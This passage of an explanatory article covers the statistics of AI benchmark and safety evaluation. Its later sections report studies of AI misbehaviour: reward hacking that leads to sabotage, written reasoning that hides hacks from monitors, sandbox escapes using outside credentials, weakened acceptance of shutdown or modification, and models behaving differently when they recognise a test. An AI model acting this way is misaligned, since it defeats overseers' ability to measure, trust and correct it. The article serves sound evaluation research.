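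A developer can avoid the problem by always reporting the last checkpoint or by averaging the scores of the last few. Averaging checkpoint scores also raised decision accuracy from 68.9% to 71.3% on the average of 30 benchmarks.

Developers can also test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied 243 models on Chatbot Arena and found that the site let a few developers do this without telling the public. Meta tested 27 private variants in the month before it released Llama 4. Some of the researchers had submitted models to the site and say this experience prompted the study.

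Messing estimated how much luck could add to the top score among 27 equally good variants. The expected increase is about twice the standard deviation of one variant's score. The table gives this increase in Elo points, the unit of the Arena's ratings. A model with a 10-point lead is expected to win about 51.4% of votes.

| How the leaderboard scores models | Median of 163 matches per model | 3,464 votes per model (projected) |
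|---|---|---|
| Human votes | 45 points | 10 points |
| One language-model judge and one prompt | 56 points | 41 points |
| Three judges and five prompts, averaged | 32 points | 7 points |

The second column uses the median number of votes that models had when they first appeared on the public leaderboard. With that many human votes, luck adds little to a model's score. Scores can be inflated much more when there is a single judge, because a developer can look for the variant that suits that judge.

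The private variants probably differed in quality, so the best score may have reflected a real advantage with the Arena's voters. In that case, the danger is that the developer releases a different version. Singh and colleagues note that nothing guaranteed the public could use the same model that was on the leaderboard. They recommend publishing every score, including those of private variants, and limiting each developer to about three private variants at a time.

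In an experiment reported in "The Leaderboard Illusion", raising the share of Arena data in the training data from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Correcting for the number of tries would not remove this gain, because it is real for prompts of that kind, but it may not extend to other uses.

### Test questions in the training data

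To show how much leakage can inflate a score, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, deliberately trained a tiny model, with 69 million parameters, on the public test sets of nine of the ten tasks in HELM Lite. It beat the best model on the leaderboard on all nine, with 98.0% on school mathematics problems compared with the leader's 95.6%. It scored 0% on the tenth task, which it hadn't trained on.

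This was a deliberate worst case. Accidental leakage, or *contamination*, usually involves a few questions among trillions of words of training text, and its effect is much harder to detect. A lower score on new questions doesn't prove contamination, because the new questions may be harder, as they were in the rebuilt ImageNet test.

A control model can help to separate the two explanations. The evaluator tests the suspect model, and another whose training data end before the old questions appeared, on both old and new questions. Then

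$$\text{contamination} \approx (\text{old}-\text{new})_{\text{suspect}} - (\text{old}-\text{new})_{\text{control}}$$

If the new questions are harder by the same amount for both models, the added difficulty cancels out of the estimate. With 500 old and 500 new questions, one answer to each and accuracies near 50%, Wang's rule gives the estimate a standard error of 3.2 points, so the evaluator would usually detect contamination only if it added about 9 points or more to the score.

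### Private, new and rewritten questions

According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), one condition for trusting a benchmark score is that the test data are independent of the models. Evaluators have three main ways to protect that independence, but each has drawbacks, especially for comparisons over time.

| Remedy | Can old and new models answer the same questions? | Main cost |
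|---|---|---|
| Keep the questions private | Yes | Outsiders can't check the questions, and repeated testing still causes selection bias |
| Add new questions regularly | Only if the evaluator retests the old models | Difficulty may change between versions |
| Rewrite existing questions | Nearly | Variants provide little independent evidence |

Private questions are best for measuring progress over several years, because evaluators give every model the same test. But if a model runs only on its developer's servers, the evaluator has to send the questions there to test it. The questions then stay private only if the developer agrees not to keep them or train on them.

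LiveBench takes the second approach and frequently updates its questions. Like the live forecasting questions described earlier, they are a safe test only for models whose training data end before the questions were written.

Frequent replacement also means that models are often tested on different questions, so their scores can't be compared question by question. Suppose each version of a benchmark has 300 questions and two models score about 50%. If both are tested on the same version, a difference of 5.7 points is significant. If they are tested on different versions, the difference must be 8.0 points, even if the versions are equally hard on average. If one version is harder, the comparison is also biased. The evaluator can solve both problems by running the older models on the new questions, but this costs money and isn't possible once a developer has withdrawn a model. Differences are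 hardest to detect in subjects with few questions. Bowyer and colleagues put LiveBench's average at 55 questions per task, which gives a score near 50% a standard error of 6.7 points.

Rewritten questions, like those in GSM-Symbolic, stay closer to the originals in difficulty. Their high correlation with the originals, which Qiu's figures show, makes them a poor way to enlarge a benchmark but a good way to detect memorised answers. The evaluator compares each original question with many variants of it, so most of the difference in difficulty cancels. With a correlation of 0.74 and enough answers to average out the prediction noise, the standard error is about a third of what it would be with the same number of unrelated new questions. This comparison can't detect a model that has trained on other variants from the same templates, because that model would do well on both the originals and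 the variants.

A benchmark can combine a fixed private set, which can measure long-term progress, with a regularly replaced set, which shows whether the scores hold up on new questions. If a model improves on the fixed set but not on the new questions, the evaluator should retest an older model on both sets before concluding that the fixed set has leaked.

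## Measuring rare misbehaviour and small changes in safety

When a model behaves well in 99% of conversations, an evaluator has few failures to count, so safety tests have to be much larger than capability tests to detect the same relative change. Developers also use safety tests repeatedly while they improve a model, which adds the problems of reuse.

### How many answers a rare failure needs

If a model misbehaves at a rate $p$ and its answers are independent, it has a probability of $(1-p)^n$ of showing no failures in $n$ trials. An evaluator who sees none can rule out every rate for which this probability is below 5%. The highest remaining rate is

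$$1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A model that never fails in 300 trials could still have a failure rate of up to about 1%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and ruling out 1 in a million takes about 3 million.

Allowing no failures also rejects many good models. A model that misbehaves in 0.05% of conversations would fail a test that allowed no failures in 3,000 conversations about 78% of the time. A test that allowed three failures in 7,750 conversations would be just as likely to catch a model that misbehaves in 0.1% of conversations, but the model with the 0.05% rate would fail it only 54% of the time.

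Comparing two versions of a model takes more data. For 80% power at the 5% level, each version must give about

$$n = 7.85\times\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent answers.

| True failure rates | Answers per version | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 | 20 and 39 |
| 0.4% and 0.9% | 4,050 | 16 and 36 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 | 24 and 47 |
| 0.01% and 0.02% | 235,000 | 24 and 47 |

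Evaluators often get more answers from a small set of questions by rewording each one. If each question has six paraphrases whose answers have a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the measured rate is $1+5\times0.3 = 2.5$ times as large as it would be with the same number of independent answers. Distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% then takes about 10,100 answers per version, from roughly 1,690 questions.

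Many studies use far fewer questions. In *emergent misalignment*, training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave on unrelated questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that studies of this effect typically use from fewer than ten questions to fifty. Collecting thousands of answers to so few questions reduces only the prediction noise.

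### A comparison that states its own precision

An evaluator can avoid measuring very rare events by asking questions on which the model misbehaves more often, then checking whether an update has changed its answers. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) developed a method for this that resembles calibrating a laboratory scale.

The main tests cover two traits. The first, which Kaplan calls self-interest, is whether the model declines resources or access that its task doesn't require. The second is whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each trait has 30 questions with six paraphrases each, and the model answers every paraphrase twice, giving 360 answers for each trait. Another language model classifies each answer as aligned or not.

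1. Compare the model's two sets of answers with each other. This is a placebo test, because the true difference is zero.
2. Fine-tune copies of the model on 6,000 medical questions, with a known share of subtly harmful answers. Kaplan calls this share the dose.
3. Compare each copy with one trained only on correct answers to the same questions. This separates the effect of harmful advice from the effect of fine-tuning itself.
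4. Calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole questions, so that paraphrases don't count as independent evidence.
5. State the minimum detectable effect at 80% power.
6. If there is no significant change, state how large a change could still exist. Kaplan uses the smallest range centred on zero that contains the 90% confidence interval.

Kaplan applied the method to Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason in writing before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which does not. The self-comparison worked as it should, since the 95% interval for self-interest excluded zero for two of the 40 model versions, the number expected by chance.

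The smallest change the 30 questions could detect was about 3 percentage points for Qwen with reasoning on, when it gave aligned answers about 95% of the time. Answers varied more with reasoning off or with Llama, and the smallest detectable change was about 6.5 to 11 points. Halving these figures would take four times as many questions.

Step 3 mattered because fine-tuning on correct medical advice alone made Llama refuse 19 percentage points fewer harmful requests. If Kaplan had compared the versions fine-tuned on harmful advice with the original model, some of that drop would have looked like an effect of the harmful advice.

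The choice of traits also shows selection bias. In a preliminary run covering seven traits, the overall aligned rate fell by an insignificant 2.6 points after harmful training, while self-interest results worsened by about 18 points. Kaplan chose the two traits with the clearest changes and wrote new questions for them. On the new questions, the self-interest change was 12 points. Some shrinkage is normal after such a choice, although the first estimate was so imprecise that chance alone could explain the difference.

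Domingues and colleagues give stronger evidence against relying on one overall score. They tested eight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets for eight kinds of misbehaviour, using 3,202 items, and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. But testing eight traits separately at the 5% level gives a 34% chance of at least one false alarm, if the traits are independent and none has changed. A Bonferroni correction keeps that chance below 5% but requires about 63% more questions for the same power.

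### The same model with reasoning on and off

Kaplan's most important result is about a setting that users can change. The table shows how much less often Qwen gave aligned answers about self-interest than the copy trained on correct advice did, and how often the model gave harmful answers to new medical questions.

| Harmful share of training data | Self-interest, reasoning on | Self-interest, reasoning off | Harmful medical answers, on | Harmful medical answers, off |
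|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 7% | 54% |

With reasoning on and 75% harmful data, the change in self-interest was within 2.9 points of zero by the rule in step 6. With reasoning off, the same model was 30 points worse, so the bound was valid only for the setting Kaplan tested. An evaluator looking only at the first result could reasonably have reported that training had hardly affected the model.

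In a separate experiment at the 75% dose, a small amount of reasoning hid most of the change, which was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points after at most 256 tokens. Filling the reasoning space with repeated dots also seemed to hide some of it, though this result is less certain. The written reasoning was aligned about as often as the answers, so the model was not simply planning to misbehave and then giving a safe answer.

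Kaplan suggests that training on examples without reasoning may have mainly changed how the model answers when it doesn't reason first. Reasoning may also give the original safety training another chance to influence the answer. The experiments don't show which explanation is right.

The 2.9-point bound is also slightly too tight, because it leaves out differences of up to about 3 points between the servers that ran the models. Kaplan also discarded answers when the model ran out of tokens while reasoning, and asked again. When Kaplan instead stopped the reasoning at 4,096 tokens and required an answer, a change of about 4 points was detectable at the 75% dose. An evaluator should therefore decide in advance how to count unfinished answers.

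These results come from two small models, and most doses had only one training run. Larger models may behave differently, but the extra work of testing both settings is small compared with the risk of missing a 30-point change.

### When another model grades the answers

An AI judge adds errors of its own. Its *true positive rate* is the share of real failures that it flags, and its *false positive rate* is the share of acceptable answers that it flags by mistake. If the true failure rate is $\theta$, the judge flags

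$$\text{FPR}+(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\,\theta$$

of all answers. Suppose the true failure rate is 1%, and the judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%. It will flag 2.9% of answers, and more than two thirds of the flagged answers will be acceptable.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how to test whether a model's failure rate is below a limit $\alpha$ despite these errors. People label a small set of answers, which gives estimates of the two error rates. The judge then grades a much larger set of $n_J$ answers. At the 5% level, the model passes if the share flagged is below

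$$\alpha' - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\alpha'(1-\alpha')}{n_J}+\frac{\alpha^2\,\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{n_1}+\frac{(1-\alpha)^2\,\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{n_0}}$$

Here $\alpha'$ is the share that the judge would flag if the true rate were exactly $\alpha$, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of failures and acceptable answers in the human-labelled set. The last two terms allow for error in estimating the judge's accuracy.

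A good judge adds a lot of information about common failures but may add none about rare ones. With the same judge, a limit of 1%, 10,000 judged answers and 500 human labels, five of them failures, a model passes only if the judge flags less than 1.8% of its answers. But the judge would flag about 2% of the answers from a model that never misbehaved, so even that model would usually fail.

Feng and colleagues also derive when adding the judge's labels makes the test more powerful than using human labels alone. With a limit of 1%, a true failure rate of 0.5% and a true positive rate of 90%, the judge helps only if its false positive rate is below about 0.2%. They warn that their approximations are less precise when failures are rare, so the calculation is only a guide. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also combines a few human labels with many from a judge, using a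 constrained statistical model.

For rare failures, a simpler solution is for people to read every answer that the judge flags. Distinguishing true rates of 0.4% and 0.9% by comparing this judge's raw flags would take about 20,300 answers per version. If people removed the false flags, about 4,500 per version would be enough, and they would have to read only about 230 answers in total. The reviewers shouldn't know which version produced which answer.

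This doesn't recover the failures the judge missed. The evaluator can estimate how many the judge misses by giving it known failures, but those need to resemble the new model's failures. When the same judge grades two versions, false positives cancel if they are equally common for both, but missed failures still make the difference look smaller, so Kaplan's argument that the judge's errors cancel is only partly right.

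In Kaplan's experiments, inconsistency in the classifier accounted for only 2–16% of the noise, so adding questions would have reduced it more than making the classifier more consistent. This inconsistency was measured by grading the same answers twice, which can't reveal mistakes that the classifier makes both times. In a separate check, the classifier recognised only 77% of answers known to contain harmful medical advice.

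Picking the judge that agrees best with the human labels also creates selection bias, so Feng and colleagues recommend choosing the judge on separate data or correcting for the number of judges tried.

### Picking the safest of 20 checkpoints

Suppose training produces 20 checkpoints that all misbehave in 1% of conversations, and the developer tests each one on 500 independent prompts. The average checkpoint has five failures. The probability that a particular checkpoint has no more than one is

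$$0.99^{500}+500\times0.01\times0.99^{499}\approx 4.0\%$$

The probability that the best of the 20 has a measured rate of 0.2% or less is therefore $1-0.96^{20}$, or about 56%.

An ordinary confidence interval would make the mistake seem justified. One failure in 500 gives a 95% upper limit of about 0.95%, so the developer could claim that the true rate is probably below 1%. A Bonferroni correction for 20 checkpoints raises the upper limit to 1.6%.

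Developers usually give every checkpoint the same 500 prompts. How this affects the result depends on why the checkpoints fail.

| How the 1% risk is spread over possible prompts | Chance that the best of 20 shows 0.2% or less |
|---|---|
| Every prompt has a 1% risk | 56% |
| 2% of prompts have a 50% risk, the rest none | 33% |
| 1% of prompts always cause misbehaviour, the rest never do | 4% |

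In the last case, all the checkpoints fail on the same prompts, so choosing between them adds no selection bias. But if the 500 prompts happen to contain few dangerous ones, every checkpoint will look safe. Averaging the 20 results wouldn't reveal this, whereas the average over 20 separate sets of prompts would be close to 1%.

Choosing the checkpoint with the best score is still sensible if the checkpoints really differ, but the developer needs new prompts to estimate its failure rate.

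### Training on a safety test

Testing on new prompts is not enough if the developer has trained the model on the test or on very similar prompts. Choosing one of 20 checkpoints can transfer at most $\log_2 20 \approx 4.3$ bits of information from the test results, but training can adjust billions of parameters to produce the answers the test rewards. The model may then do equally well on new prompts of the same type and still misbehave in other situations.

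Kaplan describes an example from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a 2025 paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues. They studied a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks during training and then misbehaved in six other evaluations, including by sabotaging work. Further safety training on chat prompts made the model look safe in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when carrying out tasks as an agent.

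The model's behaviour in chat really had improved, so no number of new chat prompts could have revealed this, and the evaluator had to test a different situation. Reading the model's reasoning also helped, since 40–80% of its misaligned responses had misaligned reasoning followed by an acceptable final answer.

Training can also make written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, not used for any released model, in which a penalty for *reward hacking* (getting a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task properly) affected the model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), language about hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention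 rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and unmentioned hacks rose from 11 to 46. Someone who only searched the reasoning for talk of shortcuts would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which makes it much more likely that the penalty caused the change.

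Google has a rule intended to prevent this. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes the company as saying that it avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. It does use their findings to fix training environments that models can exploit. The rule concerns monitors and does not commit Google to keeping a set of safety tests unused until the final model is ready.

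Other published practices partly address the problem. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* has a section on how early alignment evaluations influenced training. Outside testing can act as a held-out test if the testers don't share their prompts or detailed results during development. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), three outside organisations, including the UK AI Security Institute, tested the model underlying Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. Readers would learn more if developers stated, for each safety result, whether they used the test to train the model, choose a checkpoint or only report the outcome.

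### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Let $a$ be the share of test prompts that it recognises, $m_r$ its rate of misbehaviour on those prompts and $m_u$ its rate on the others. The test measures

$$a\,m_r+(1-a)\,m_u$$

A model might misbehave in 2% of the conversations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of the test prompts, the measured rate will be 0.4%. Testing a million more prompts would make that estimate more precise, but the rate in real use could still be 2%.

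Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and most could be solved only by escaping the sandbox. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 21% for Mythos 5.1. If the scenarios are independent, the difference between 3.1% and 3.3% is well within sampling error, while the drop from 21% to 3.1% is about 17 standard errors.

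Chance therefore can't explain the improvement over Mythos 5.1. But Mythos 5.2 and its sister model also said they suspected they were being tested, and did so more often than any other recent Claude model. Some of the improvement might appear only in tests, and the standard error doesn't measure how much. Anthropic acknowledges that this suspicion makes real-world behaviour harder to predict. It also relies on monitoring during training, reviews of internal use, outside tests and research on the model's internal workings.

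Counting how often a model says it is being tested doesn't solve the problem. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 often recognised tests or reasoned about being graded, but didn't always say so. A reader's comment on *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* also notes that recognising a test sometimes made the models in that study act more safely and sometimes less safely. An evaluator can't add a safety margin without knowing which effect is larger.

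Kaplan looked for signs of this and found that the most test-like questions changed no more or less than the others. This is only mildly reassuring, because few of the questions could pass for real conversations. Two AI judges gave the questions an average of 6 out of 7 for resemblance to a test.

Researchers with access to a model's internals can also try adjusting its activations to make it behave in tests as it does with real users. Kaplan describes a 2025 experiment in which Hua and colleagues did this with a model they had trained to behave differently in tests. The experiment does not show whether the method works on a model that learned to recognise tests in ordinary training.

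*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic's verdict of very low risk for the model was more reassuring than the evidence justified. It cites doubtful behavioural measures, the model's recognition that it was being tested, and judges very similar to the model they graded. It does not claim that the model is unsafe. All three objections concern what the tests measured, so larger samples would not resolve them.

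### A plan for one evaluation

Suppose a developer has updated an office assistant that can edit and delete a user's files. Training has produced 20 checkpoints, and users can switch the assistant's reasoning on or off. The developer wants to release the update only if it misbehaves in fewer than 0.5% of tasks.

1. **Define the failure and the limit.** Misbehaviour means deleting a file without permission or giving a false account of what the assistant did. An unfinished task counts as a failure if either happened before it stopped. The limit applies with reasoning on and with reasoning off.

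2. **Collect the tasks.** Take 3,300 tasks from real use, with permission, and no more than one from each customer. Run them in copies of the original file systems. Assign 500 at random to choosing a checkpoint and lock the other 2,800 away for the final test. Nobody may train on either set.

3. **Check the judge.** Choose the judge and its instructions on separate examples. Then give it 200 known failures by earlier models, performing similar tasks. If it catches 180, the 95% lower limit for its true positive rate is about 86%, so the plan can assume 85%. People will review everything it flags.

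4. **Choose one checkpoint.** Run all 20 on the 500 tasks, in both settings. Release the last checkpoint unless another is clearly better, and don't publish the winning score as an estimate of its safety.

5. **Look for changes in behaviour.** Compare the chosen checkpoint with the current assistant on 120 questions per trait, each with six paraphrases. Test self-interest and acceptance of oversight, with reasoning on and off. Include a comparison of the current assistant with itself, and a copy trained on a known dose of harmful advice. If the answers vary as much as Qwen's did with reasoning off, the test should detect changes of about 5 points after a correction for four comparisons. A larger drop delays the release until the developer understands it.

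6. **Run the final test once.** Give the chosen checkpoint all 2,800 tasks in each setting. It passes if people confirm no more than six failures in either. A model at the 0.5% limit would pass in one setting less than 5% of the time if the judge catches at least 85% of failures. Allowing another 5% for an error in that assumption, the risk of a false pass is at most about 10%. Requiring a pass in both settings can't increase this risk, so it needs no further correction.

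7. **Check that a good model can pass.** If the true failure rate is 0.1% in both settings and the judge catches 90% of failures, the model will pass both tests at least 97% of the time. If the rate is 0.2%, the chance is somewhere between 51% and 76%. A developer who expects a rate of 0.2% should collect more tasks before starting.

8. **Decide in advance what happens after a failure.** The simplest rule is to collect 2,800 new tasks. To allow two attempts on the same tasks, the final set needs about 3,100, and the developer may learn only that the first candidate failed. Seeing which tasks it failed would turn the final set into training material.

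9. **Publish the whole procedure.** Report the number of checkpoints, the number of attempts, both final failure counts, the judge's error rates and the smallest change that step 5 could detect. State which tests influenced training.

10. **Repeat the measurement after release.** Draw 2,800 new tasks at random from real use, again with permission, and grade them in the same way. Five confirmed failures in the final test and 23 in real use would be a difference of more than three standard errors. The assistant might have recognised the test, or users might have started giving it riskier tasks. Running the new tasks again in the test environment would help to separate the two explanations, since riskier tasks should cause more failures there as well.
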